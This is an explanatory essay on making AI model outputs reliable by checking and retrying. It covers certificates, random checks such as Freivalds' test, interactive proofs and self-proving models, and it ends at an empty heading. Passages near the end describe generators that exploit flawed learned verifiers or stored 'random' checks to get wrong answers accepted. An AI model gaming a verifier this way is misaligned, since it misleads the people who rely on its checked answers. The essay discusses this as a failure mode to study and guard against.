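# Making unreliable AI answers reliable by checking them: the Monte Carlo to Las Vegas conversion and its limits

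## The textbook conversion from Monte Carlo to Las Vegas

A randomised algorithm makes random choices while it runs, so two runs on the same input can go differently. A Monte Carlo algorithm is a randomised algorithm that finishes within a bounded time, but its answer may be wrong. A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised algorithm that never gives a wrong answer, but it may take a long time or report that it has failed. If there is a quick and error-free way to check the answer, rerunning a Monte Carlo algorithm until its answer passes the check turns it into a Las Vegas algorithm.

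Developers now put the same loop around AI models. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) answers many questions correctly and others wrongly, and its answer to the same question can change between attempts. Whether checking and retrying makes such a model reliable depends on a few conditions, all of which the textbook proof uses.

### Babai's definitions

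"Monte Carlo", after the casino, has been a name for computing with random numbers since the 1940s. *Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing* (Babai, 1979) proposed the name "Las Vegas" for "stronger procedures where the correctness of the result can be checked". In Babai's definition, a Monte Carlo algorithm outputs a value that its user believes to be F(x), the right answer on input x, and the chance of error is below 1/3. A Las Vegas algorithm outputs either F(x) or a question mark, and the chance of a question mark is below 1/2. The chance of getting only question marks in k runs is therefore below 1 in 2^k.

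Babai's own algorithm studies the symmetries of a graph (a set of points, some of them joined by lines). It starts from a large group of symmetries whose size is known and works down through a chain of smaller groups. At each step it estimates, by random sampling, how many times smaller the next group is. Sampling can miss cases, so an estimate may be too low but never too high. The algorithm then multiplies the estimates. If the product equals the known size of the starting group, every estimate must be right, so the algorithm's answer is correct. If the product is smaller, the algorithm outputs "?".

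The standard textbook, *Randomized Algorithms* (Motwani and Raghavan, 1995), uses "Las Vegas" a little differently, for an algorithm that always returns the right answer and varies only in its running time. Its example is a sorting procedure that picks a random element, splits the list into smaller and larger elements, and sorts each part the same way. The list always comes out sorted, and unlucky picks only add comparisons. The difference is small, because anyone can rerun Babai's version until it outputs something other than a question mark, which takes fewer than two runs on average.

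### The theorem and its proof

Motwani and Raghavan set the conversion as an exercise. Suppose a Monte Carlo algorithm takes expected time at most T on an input and answers correctly with probability at least p. Suppose also that a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects one candidate answer, decides correctly in time t. Then there is a Las Vegas algorithm that is always right and takes expected time at most (T + t)/p.

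The algorithm is the loop already described:

1. Run the Monte Carlo algorithm with fresh random choices.
2. Give its answer to the verifier.
3. If the verifier accepts, return the answer. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Any answer the loop returns is correct, because the loop returns only answers that the verifier has accepted, and the verifier accepts no wrong ones. Computer scientists call such a verifier sound. This half of the proof does not use p or require the runs to be independent of each other.

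The running time needs more. Each round produces a correct answer with probability at least p, and because the verifier accepts correct answers, each round ends the loop with at least that probability. Round k takes place only if the k − 1 rounds before it all failed. With fresh randomness in every round, the chance of that is at most (1 − p)^(k−1). A round that does take place costs at most T + t on average, whatever happened earlier. Adding up the expected cost of all the rounds gives

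(T + t) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = (T + t)/p,

where the geometric series in the brackets sums to 1/p provided that p is above zero. It makes no difference if wrong answers take longer to produce than right ones, because T averages over both.

So there are four assumptions, and they fail in different ways.

Each round must use fresh random choices. If every round reuses the first round's choices, a wrong first answer repeats forever. For example, if an algorithm is right 20% of the time on its first run and then copies that answer, the loop never ends in 80% of cases. Weaker dependence between runs does less damage, but the bound (T + t)/p no longer follows.

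*A success probability above zero on this input.* The p in the theorem belongs to one particular input, and an average over many inputs is no substitute. An algorithm that is always right on a fifth of all inputs and always wrong on the rest has an average success rate of 20%. Repeating it gains nothing on any input. (Running the loop does not require knowing p, only that it is positive. Predicting how long the loop will take does require it.)

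Correctness depends only on the assumption that the check never accepts a wrong answer. If that assumption fails, the loop can stop early with a wrong answer and no warning, whereas a failure of the other assumptions makes the loop slow or endless.

If the verifier accepts a correct answer only with probability τ in each round, then τp replaces p and the expected time becomes (T + t)/(τp). A verifier that rejects half of the correct answers doubles the expected time but does no other harm.

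Suppose a run takes 60 seconds and succeeds one time in five, and the check takes one second. The expected time is 61/0.2 = 305 seconds, or five rounds. The loop is more likely than not to finish within four rounds, but the chance of needing more than 20 rounds, about 20 minutes, is 0.8^20, or 1.2%. After 62 rounds, a little over an hour, the chance of still having no answer falls below one in a million. Checking takes only five of the 305 seconds on average. If the check took as long as the run, the expected time would be 600 seconds, so the conversion is attractive mainly where checking is much faster than solving.

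### Stopping a run that takes too long

Going from Las Vegas to Monte Carlo is easier and needs no verifier. The new algorithm runs the old one with a time limit and outputs an arbitrary answer if the old one has not finished by then. Markov's inequality limits how often this happens. It says that a quantity that is never negative and has average E reaches c × E with probability at most 1/c, since otherwise the average would exceed E. A Las Vegas algorithm with expected running time E, stopped after 10E, therefore fails with probability at most 10%.

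Markov's inequality uses only the average, so its bound is often far above the true probability. In the example above, ten times the average is 3,050 seconds, enough for 50 rounds. The true chance that all 50 fail is 0.8^50, about 1 in 70,000.

The algorithm's output when it is stopped matters more than the exact time limit. If it returns a guess, it becomes an ordinary Monte Carlo algorithm, and the user cannot tell that guess from an answer that passed the check. It remains a Las Vegas algorithm in Babai's sense, with a time limit and no wrong answers, if it returns a question mark instead. Returning "no answer" when nothing has passed within the budget is generally called abstention.

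Stopping and restarting can also save time. An algorithm that finishes in one second half the time and otherwise needs 1,000 seconds takes about 500 seconds on average. Restarting it with new random choices whenever it hasn't finished after one second cuts the average to two seconds. Motwani and Raghavan cite work on how to choose such time limits well, by Alt, Guibas and others and later by Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman.

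### Majority voting

When answers can't be checked, the usual remedy is to run the algorithm many times and return the most frequent answer. For a yes/no question on which each run is right with probability 3/4, a majority vote over three runs cuts the error from 25% to about 16%, and eleven runs cut it to about 3.4%. The error falls exponentially with the number of runs but never reaches zero.

The number of votes needed depends on the margin. Motwani and Raghavan contrast two classes of problems, BPP and PP. In BPP, each run is right with probability at least 3/4, so a modest number of votes makes the error negligible. In PP, each run need only be right more than half the time, by any margin however small. If the margin is 1 in 2^n, where n is the length of the input, the number of votes needed grows exponentially with n, which makes voting impractical.

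With more than two possible answers, the right answer need not have a majority; it only has to be more common than any single wrong one. Suppose it turns up in 20% of runs. If the other 80% scatter over hundreds of different mistakes, voting will find it. If one tempting mistake turns up in 30% of runs, voting will settle on the mistake, and more votes will only make the wrong result more stable. A verifier would pick out the right answer in either case, after five runs on average. (Voting also needs answers that can coincide. Two correct computer programs hardly ever match letter for letter.)

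Language models show this gap in practice. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a single sampled answer was right 24% of the time on a set of 441 hard problems. The paper compares majority voting with coverage, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. With 16 attempts per problem, coverage was well above the accuracy of majority voting, and one rule for selecting among the candidates closed only 12.5% of the difference. For some problems, the attempts included a correct answer but there was no reliable way to recognise it.

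### Minimum cut, where nobody had a fast check

A cut divides the points of a graph into two groups, and its size is the number of lines between the groups. The minimum cut is the one with the smallest size. In a communication network, that size is the smallest number of links that must fail to disconnect the network.

Motwani and Raghavan present a short Monte Carlo algorithm for finding a minimum cut, due to David Karger. It picks a line at random, merges the two points at its ends, and repeats until only two points remain. It then outputs the lines between them. Suppose one minimum cut has k lines. The algorithm outputs this cut if it never picks one of those lines. Every point has at least k lines, because otherwise cutting off that point alone would give a smaller cut, so a graph with n points has at least kn/2 lines. The chance that the first pick is one of the cut's k lines is therefore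 at most 2/n. The same argument applies at each later step with one point fewer, and multiplying the chances of avoiding the cut's lines gives a success probability of at least 2/(n(n − 1)).

For 100 points that is 1 in 4,950. With a fast verifier, the loop would return a certified minimum cut after at most 4,950 runs on average. Without one, the user fixes the number of runs in advance and keeps the smallest cut found. About 68,000 runs reduce the chance of error to one in a million, but the output still doesn't show whether the search succeeded.

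A smallest cut is hard to check because counting its lines doesn't rule out a smaller one. A cut of size 7 shows that the minimum is at most 7, but not that there is no cut of size 6. *Minimum Cuts in Near-Linear Time* (Karger 2008, a result that goes back to 1996) gave a much faster Monte Carlo algorithm, which runs in about m log³ n time for a graph with m lines. Karger conceded that "there is no fast way to certify the correctness of the final answer". The fastest known check was to solve the problem again with a slower algorithm that used no randomness. Karger ends the paper by wishing for a minimum-cut "certifier" that would turn the algorithm into a Las Vegas one.

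The gap has since narrowed, though not exactly as Karger hoped. Kawarabayashi and Thorup (2014), in *Deterministic Edge Connectivity in Near-Linear Time*, found an algorithm without randomness that runs in near-linear time on graphs without weights or parallel lines. Henzinger, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Near-Linear Time Minimum Cut in Weighted Graphs*, extended this to graphs whose lines carry weights. These algorithms can serve as a check, but anyone who has run one no longer needs the Monte Carlo answer. Randomised algorithms are still somewhat faster. Kenneth-Mordoch (2026), in *Faster Pseudo-Deterministic Minimum Cut*, gives the randomised time for weighted graphs as m log² n, compared with m times a much higher power of log n for the deterministic method.

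A certificate, meaning extra output that lets a verifier confirm an answer quickly, would be closer to the original goal. In *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries*, Lee (2026) measures work only by the number of questions of the form "how much weight crosses this division of the points?". Lee proves that for every graph with n points, the answers to some set of roughly n log² n such questions determine the size of the minimum cut. The paper's deterministic algorithm for finding the cut asks many more, roughly n^1.5 up to logarithmic factors. However, the certifying questions may be chosen with full knowledge of the graph. So a short certificate exists, but producing it is a separate task from outputting the cut, and a generator may do only the latter.

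### Primality, where one answer proves itself

In testing whether a whole number is prime, by contrast, the strength of the evidence depends on the answer. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is prime and a is a whole number that is not a multiple of n, then a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Take n = 15 and a = 2. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves remainder 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without finding a factor. A remainder of 1 would not have proved that 15 is prime, since some composite numbers (numbers with factors other than 1 and themselves) also pass the test. A few, such as 561, pass for every a that shares no factor with them other than 1.

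In the 1970s Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen based a randomised test on a stricter property of primes. If n is composite, at least half of all choices of a will show that n lacks this property. An answer of "composite" is certain to be correct. If the test answers "prime" after 20 independent rounds, either n is prime or an event with a chance below one in a million has occurred. Babai took this test as the model of a Monte Carlo algorithm because the answer "prime" came with no check.

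Complexity theorists describe the asymmetry with two classes of yes/no problems. A problem is in RP if a fast randomised algorithm never answers "yes" wrongly and, when the true answer is yes, answers "yes" at least half the time. It is in coRP if the same holds with "yes" and "no" exchanged. "Fast" means that the algorithm's running time is at most some polynomial in the length of the input. The Solovay–Strassen test puts primality in coRP, since only its "no" answers ("not prime") are certain to be correct.

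The missing half came from two later results. *PRIMES is in P* (Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, 2004) recounts that Goldwasser and Kilian found a randomised algorithm in 1986 that produces short certificates of primality for almost all primes, and that Adleman and Huang then modified it to work on every input. According to *Favorite Theorems* (2004), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, this put primality in RP in 1987, and therefore in ZPP, the class of problems that have a Las Vegas algorithm with polynomial expected time.

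That step rests on a general fact, ZPP = RP ∩ coRP, whose proof uses both conversions of this section. If a problem lies in both RP and coRP, we can alternate between an algorithm that can prove "yes" and one that can prove "no" until one of them proves its answer. In each round, the algorithm that can prove the correct answer does so with probability at least 1/2, so the expected number of rounds is at most two, and the answer is never wrong. Conversely, a Las Vegas algorithm stopped after twice its expected time has finished with probability at least 1/2, by Markov's inequality. If it has not finished, answering "no" by default gives an RP algorithm, and answering "yes" gives a coRP one.

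Primality testing turned out not to need randomness. In 2002, Agrawal and colleagues announced a polynomial-time test that makes no random choices.

### An AI model as the generator

A language model normally writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of possibilities, so each sampled answer is one run of a Monte Carlo algorithm. The model is the generator, the source of candidate answers. T is the time it takes to write one answer, and p is the chance that an answer to the given problem is correct. If the randomness is turned off, the first assumption of the proof fails, because the model then tends to repeat the same answer.

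In one setting of *SWE-Proof* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 made four independent attempts at each of 500 software problems. On average, it passed the benchmark's audit on 49.6% of the problems. It passed every time on 24% of them, failed every time on 28%, and had mixed results on 49%. So p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, differs a great deal from problem to problem, and an average near one half describes rather few of them. Four failures also don't mean that p is zero, because a model with p = 0.2 on a problem will fail all four attempts 41% of the time.

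*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) treats a language model and a formal verifier as a random process that moves between stages, with a probability δ of reducing the error at each step. For any δ above zero, the process reaches the verified stage with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most 4/δ. This is more or less the textbook argument with δ in place of p, and it has the same weakness. The proof assumes that δ is positive, and only experiment can show whether that is true for a given model and problem.

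*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) writes τ for the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f for the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Many papers call these the true and false positive rates. Together, τ, f and p determine how the loop behaves.

| Term | Meaning | In the textbook theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, p | Chance that one attempt at this problem is correct | Above 0 |
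| True acceptance rate, τ | Chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer | 1 |
| False acceptance rate, f | Chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer | 0 |
| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are correct | 100% |
| Coverage | Chance that at least one of N attempts is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^N | Approaches 1 as N grows |
| Abstention | Returning "no answer" when the budget runs out | Never happens, since the loop has no budget |

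Users of the answers care most about precision, and when f = 0 it is 100% however poor the generator is. Accepted answers from a model that is right once in a thousand attempts are as trustworthy as those from a model that is right half the time, though they take 500 times as many attempts. When f is above zero, precision also depends on the quality of the generator.

In practice every loop around an AI model has a budget, so it also needs a rule for giving up. With p = 0.2, a perfect verifier and a limit of 20 attempts, the system abstains on 1.2% of such problems and answers the rest correctly. Reporting precision alone can mislead, because a system can raise its precision by declining the hard questions. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) therefore reports both the accuracy among accepted items and the share of all items accepted.

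## What makes a check cheap and sound

The conversion needs a verifier that takes less work to run than solving the problem and never accepts a wrong answer. Some problems have answers that are easy to check as they stand, but others require the generator to supply extra evidence, or the verifier to make random choices or query the generator.

### Certificates

The satisfiability problem is to find values that make a formula of true/false variables true, such as (a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c). With 100 variables there are 2^100 combinations, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst formulas. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the formula, so the solution serves as its own certificate. In this example, setting a and c to true and b to false makes all three brackets true.

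Checking the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 takes slightly more. If a program outputs 18, two divisions confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but the same test would accept 6. So the program also outputs two integers, 4 and −5, for which 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must then divide 18, so it can't be larger than 18. In general, a positive integer d is the greatest common divisor of a and b if it divides both and d = ax + by for some integers x and y. The wrong answer 6 has no such certificate, because every number of the form 252x + 198y is a multiple of 18.

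A certifying algorithm is a program that outputs a certificate with every answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys the field and counts more than 100 of them. It traces part of the field's history to a bug in the software library LEDA. In 1991 LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who ran the library, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. The published algorithm was correct, but the implementation contained a mistake that took them days to find.

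They decided that the program should justify both of its possible answers. For a planar graph, it outputs a layout. For a non-planar graph, it points out one of two small forbidden patterns in the graph: five points that are all connected to each other, or two groups of three points with every point in one group connected to every point in the other. The connections may run through further points. A theorem by Kuratowski guarantees that every non-planar graph contains one of these patterns, but the user doesn't need that theorem to check the answer. The user only needs to understand why neither pattern can be drawn on paper without a crossing.

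Certificates suit an untrusted generator because the verifier needs a reason why the certificate proves the answer, but no knowledge of how the generator found it. McConnell and colleagues also prove that a programmer can make any deterministic program certifying in a weak sense, with at most a constant-factor slowdown, given a formal proof that the program is correct. The theorem doesn't help with a language model, since nobody has a proof that its answers are correct.

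The checking program can also contain bugs, but it is usually much shorter than the program it checks, so formally proving it correct is feasible. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes such proofs for checkers from LEDA, done in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs).

Certificates cannot always be produced quickly. If a Monte Carlo algorithm had a certificate that was quick to produce and a fast deterministic checker, the textbook conversion would turn it into a Las Vegas algorithm of about the same speed. So where the best known Las Vegas algorithm is much slower than the best Monte Carlo one, nobody has found such a certificate and checker. McConnell and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo algorithms "resist deterministic certification". One alternative is to let the checker use randomness too.

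### Random checks

German schools used to teach a quick test of multiplication called casting out nines, which al-Khwarizmi had described in his book on algebra. To test 47 × 68 = 3,196, you add the digits of each number repeatedly until one digit remains. 47 reduces to 2 and 68 to 5, and the product of 2 and 5 is 10, which reduces to 1. 3,196 also reduces to 1, so the result passes. The wrong answer 3,916 passes too, because swapping digits never changes their sum.

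Summing the digits is equivalent to taking the remainder on division by 9, so the test misses every error that is a multiple of 9. Dividing by a randomly chosen prime instead makes these errors likely to be caught. The error in 3,916 is 720, whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5, so the other 22 of the 25 primes below 100 all expose it. Larger errors can have more prime factors, but the number grows slowly, so a prime chosen at random from a large enough pool catches any given error with high probability.

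Rūsiņš Freivalds published a similar test for matrix products in 1977. A matrix is a square table of numbers, here with n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them, A and B, by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Suppose a generator claims that the product is C. One round of Freivalds' test goes as follows:

1. Toss n coins to get a column x of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by x, and multiply A by the result.
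3. Multiply C by x.
4. Accept if the two results agree, and reject otherwise.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes n² steps, so a round takes about 3n² steps. If C is right, the results always agree.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose the generator gets only the last entry wrong, giving (10, 9) as the second row. With x = (0, 1), steps 2 and 3 give (4, 8) and (4, 9), so the verifier rejects the answer. It also rejects with x = (1, 1). The other two possible columns, (1, 0) and (0, 0), multiply the wrong entry by 0, so the answer passes.

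One half is also the lowest possible chance of catching an error. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The test compares two columns whose difference is D times x, and the i-th number in that difference is d × x_j plus terms that don't involve x_j. Once all the coins except the one for x_j have been tossed, those other terms are fixed, and at most one of the two values 0 and 1 for x_j can make the total zero. The test therefore catches the error with probability at least 1/2.

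New coins in each round make the rounds independent, so a wrong product passes k rounds with probability at most 2^−k. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 40 rounds cost about 1% as much as the school method and leave a chance below one in a trillion. Even if the loop tests a thousand wrong products before a right one turns up, the chance that it accepts any of them stays below one in a billion. (Asking an AI judge for 40 verdicts gives no such guarantee, because its errors needn't be independent.)

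The proof does not depend on where C came from, so the bound covers random slips, systematic bugs and forgeries by an opponent who knows the test, provided that x is chosen at random after C is fixed. An opponent who knows in advance that x will be (1, 1) can replace the row (4, 4) with (9, −1), which is certain to pass because both rows add up to 8. If a program tests every candidate with the same stored "random" numbers, a generator that learns from its rejections may find such a forgery.

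*Trustworthy Monte Carlo* (Harviainen, Kaski and Koivisto, 2022) applies the same principle to counting problems, which usually lack certificates. It encodes the problem as a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 5x + 1, whose coefficients reveal the solution. The generator sends the coefficients. The verifier then picks a random point, uses the original problem to compute the true polynomial's value there, and compares it with the value of the generator's polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D points, so picking from a range much larger than D makes an undetected error unlikely. In favourable cases the check takes roughly the square root of the work of solving. For one counting problem, the permanent of a matrix with 40 rows, that is about a million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring smaller factors.

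Their method also works for estimates from random sampling. If the generator drew the random numbers itself, there would be no single correct result to check, so the verifier draws them and sends them to the generator. The rest of the computation then has only one correct result.

### Checking a program with its own answers

In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1989) started a theory of checkers that need no certificate but may run the suspect program again on other inputs. With high probability, the checker must accept if the program is right on every input and reject if the program's answer on the input at hand is wrong. If that answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may do either.

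One example is a checker for a program that decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the program answers that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to pick one of the two, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G. If G and H are not isomorphic, a correct program always answers yes when the coin picked G and no when it picked H. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks exactly like a shuffled copy of H, so the program's answer has only a one-in-two chance of matching the coin. The chance that a wrong answer survives 20 such questions is below one in a million. If the program instead answers that G and H are isomorphic, the checker uses further runs to find the relabelling, which is a certificate.

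In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld went a step further, from detecting errors to repairing them. Suppose a program multiplies numbers modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder on division by 101) and is right for 99% of all pairs, but always wrong for 12 × 35. To repair this, split each factor at random. With the random numbers 70 and 90, 12 becomes 70 + 43 and 35 becomes 90 + 46, both modulo 101. The product is then the sum of four smaller ones:

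Modulo 101, 70 × 90 + 70 × 46 + 43 × 90 + 43 × 46 ≡ 38 + 89 + 32 + 59 = 218, which leaves a remainder of 16.

That is the right answer, since 12 × 35 = 420 also leaves 16. Each of the four pairs, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the program gets it wrong with probability 1%. All four are right with probability at least 96%, and a majority vote over enough random splits makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes.

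Self-correction turns a high average success rate over many inputs, which the textbook proof cannot use, into a guarantee for each input. It works because the structure of multiplication lets us rewrite a hard case as random ones. Nobody knows how to rewrite a question about a contract, or a bug in a web server, as four random questions whose answers determine the answer to the original.

### Interactive proofs

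The graph checker's coin-tossing questions work just as well if a person or an unknown machine answers them. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim by answering its questions. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and Babai independently introduced a slightly different form the same year. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover, however powerful, can convince it of a false one except with some small probability. A certificate is the special case in which the prover sends one message and the verifier asks nothing.

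Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, establishes which problems have interactive proofs. IP is the class of problems with an interactive proof whose verifier runs in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the two classes are equal, a fast verifier can check answers that would take it exponential time to find, including answers for which nobody knows a short certificate.

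The main technique, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had found shortly before, can be illustrated with the formula "x or y". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula has the same values as the polynomial x + y − xy. Adding up the polynomial over all four combinations of 0 and 1 gives the number of combinations that make the formula true, which is three. All arithmetic is again modulo 101. Suppose a prover claims that the sum is four.

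1. The verifier asks for the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, written as a function of x. The true function is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the prover has to send something else, say 2x + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The prover's function gives 15, and the true one gives 8. The prover must now defend 15 as the sum of 7 + y − 7y over y = 0 and y = 1.
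3. The prover sends y + 7, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 15. The verifier picks a random y, say 5, and gets 12. Its own calculation, 7 + 5 − 35, leaves 78, so it rejects.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so each random choice lets the false claim pass with probability at most 1/101. Checking a formula with 100 variables takes 100 such rounds, whereas counting directly means trying 2^100 combinations. For such a formula, the polynomials have higher degrees, and a larger modulus keeps the error small. The claimed count may also be zero, meaning that *no* combination makes the formula true.

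The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI model has. In the counting example, even an honest prover may need exponential time. Researchers have therefore developed "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in much less, but these cover a narrower range of problems.

The other limit is that the task must have a mathematical definition. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study computations that consult an outside source, such as a human expert or the web. The standard proofs fail there because the verifier can't express the source as a polynomial. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that no general method exists, because the verifier has to repeat every consultation if the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues find efficient proofs for robust computations, meaning those whose result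 stays the same if a small fraction ε of the source's answers change. The number of consultations the verifier needs then grows with 1/ε and hardly at all with the total. If ε is 1%, the verifier needs some multiple of 100 consultations, even if the full task involves a million.

Chen and colleagues argue that tasks involving human judgement should be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. Their own opening example is a long legal contract that a model has written and a human would have to read passage by passage. But one bad clause can ruin a contract, and "every clause is sound" is about as far from robust as a claim can be. (Debate, which sets a second prover against the first, is another approach to such tasks.)

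### Training a model to prove its answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model to act as the prover. They note that a model's 90% score on an algebra benchmark doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the particular question a user asks. A "self-proving" model outputs an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. The model needs to succeed only on most inputs, but the verifier's soundness must hold for every input and against every prover, including one that has read the verifier's code, as long as the prover doesn't know the verifier's random questions in advance.

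They describe two ways to train the model. In the first, it learns to imitate recorded exchanges in which the verifier accepted. In the second, which they call reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. The second method works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

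For the experiment they went back to greatest common divisors, with a small language model of 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000. The proof consisted of the whole numbers x and y from the identity above. They tested on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitation of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
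| The same, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitation, with intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Giving a right answer and proving it turned out to be separate skills. After training by imitation alone, the model gave a correct answer without a valid proof on more than a third of the pairs, and the verifier had to reject all of those. The user therefore gets fewer answers, but the ones that pass are still correct. The experiment is also modest. The verifier sent the model no questions, so the experiment tested certificates rather than interaction, and it used a problem that a few lines of ordinary code solve perfectly. Each new kind of problem would also need its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model.

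The second training method has had the larger following. They describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and colleagues introduced later in 2024 and developers now use widely, as an implementation of it. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). Developers adopted the training signal without the soundness requirement. Many of these rewards come from running tests that can miss errors, or from comparing a final answer with a stored one, which works only where someone already knows the answer.

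Other researchers have replaced the fixed verifier with a model. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well as the prover, so that nobody has to design the verifier by hand. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses existing language models in both roles, without further training. It does not claim formal soundness, because a model near the limit of its competence may miss a flawed argument. Instead, it examines whether accepted answers are more reliable in practice than rejected ones. Zhang and Sedoc had offered formal guarantees for such exchanges in 2025, with a human as the verifier, but these assume an idealised verifier and independent rounds, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) acknowledges. These systems can easily adopt the structure of an interactive proof, but they don't inherit its guarantee, which came from a theorem about one particular verifier.

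### "Here is a bug" and "there is no bug"

A bug report can include an input on which the program gives a wrong result, and anyone can check the report by running the program on that input. No single input can establish that a program has no bugs, because that is a claim about all possible inputs.

Checking that a word occurs in a text takes less work than checking that it doesn't. If the word occurs, its position is a certificate, and checking it means comparing a few letters. If it doesn't occur, the certificate in McConnell and colleagues lists one mismatched letter for every position where the word could start. For a text of a million letters, that is about a million entries, and checking them takes about as long as searching.

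A claim that a solution is optimal is also a claim that something doesn't exist, namely a better solution. That is why Karger's minimum cuts were hard to check.

Some of these claims do have short certificates, thanks to a theorem that ties the absence of one thing to the presence of another. Linear programming, the problem of maximising a total under limits that are all simple sums, is the standard example. Suppose a bakery earns 3 euros on a tray of bread and 2 euros on a tray of rolls. The oven holds four trays, and there is flour for at most three trays of bread. Three trays of bread and one of rolls earn 11 euros. To see that no plan earns more, double the oven limit and add the flour limit. With b trays of bread and r trays of rolls,

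2 × (b + r) + b ≤ 2 × 4 + 3, that is, 3b + 2r ≤ 11.

The left-hand side equals the bakery's income. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate, and duality theory guarantees that every linear program with an optimal solution has such multipliers. Kuratowski's theorem likewise guarantees a certificate for every graph that has no planar drawing.

No such theorem is known for satisfiability. If every formula without a solution had a short certificate proving it has none, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. The interactive proof above avoids this problem only by relying on a prover that may need exponential time. For software, a formal proof can certify that a program is right on every input, and a proof assistant can check the proof, but someone or something has to find it first.

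An unsuccessful search is sometimes good evidence too, as in the Solovay–Strassen test for primes, where each round has a known chance of exposing a composite number. A search for bugs has no such guarantee, since a fault may appear on only one input in a billion. When an AI model looks for bugs and reports none, p (here the chance that an attempt finds a bug if there is one) is unknown, so we can't calculate how strong the evidence is that there are no bugs. It is often better to change the question, for example from "find the shortest route", which usually doesn't suit the conversion, to "find a route under 500 km", which does.

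### Three requirements on a verifier

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, ask that a verifier be sound, take little computation compared with generating a candidate, and stay reliable when a generator has been optimised to pass it. The textbook theorem already includes the first two conditions. The third is new because a textbook algorithm doesn't change in response to the check, whereas developers adapt an AI system to it by picking the best-scoring of many candidates or training the model on the verifier's verdicts.

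Reddy M and Karmakar tested the effect on a toy problem. The task was to reconstruct a hidden program of four steps, each drawn from six operations such as doubling or squaring. A candidate's true score was the share of eight examples on which it gave the right output. One verifier ran the candidates and computed their true scores. The other predicted the scores from the operations each candidate contained, using a simple statistical model fitted to 1,000 scored programs for each task. Each verifier then selected the candidate it scored highest from N random ones.

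With a single candidate there is nothing to choose between, so the average true score was 0.08 for both verifiers. With 2,048 candidates, the verifier that ran the programs reached 0.83. The true scores of the candidates that the statistical model ranked highest improved up to about 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, while their predicted scores kept rising. In a second experiment with a much larger set of possible programs, the true score levelled off instead of collapsing, so a decline is not inevitable. The statistical model was also deliberately crude, but it stayed the same as the number of candidates increased.

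Selection favours whatever passes, including wrong answers that the verifier overrates. A false acceptance rate measured on typical wrong answers is a poor guide to how often the verifier accepts these. The bounds for the greatest common divisor identity and for Freivalds' test with fresh random bits hold for every wrong answer, however the generator was trained, so for these checks the third requirement follows from the first. If a verifier's error rate comes from a sample, the third requirement has to be tested separately, and again whenever the generator changes.

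## How many attempts an AI model needs

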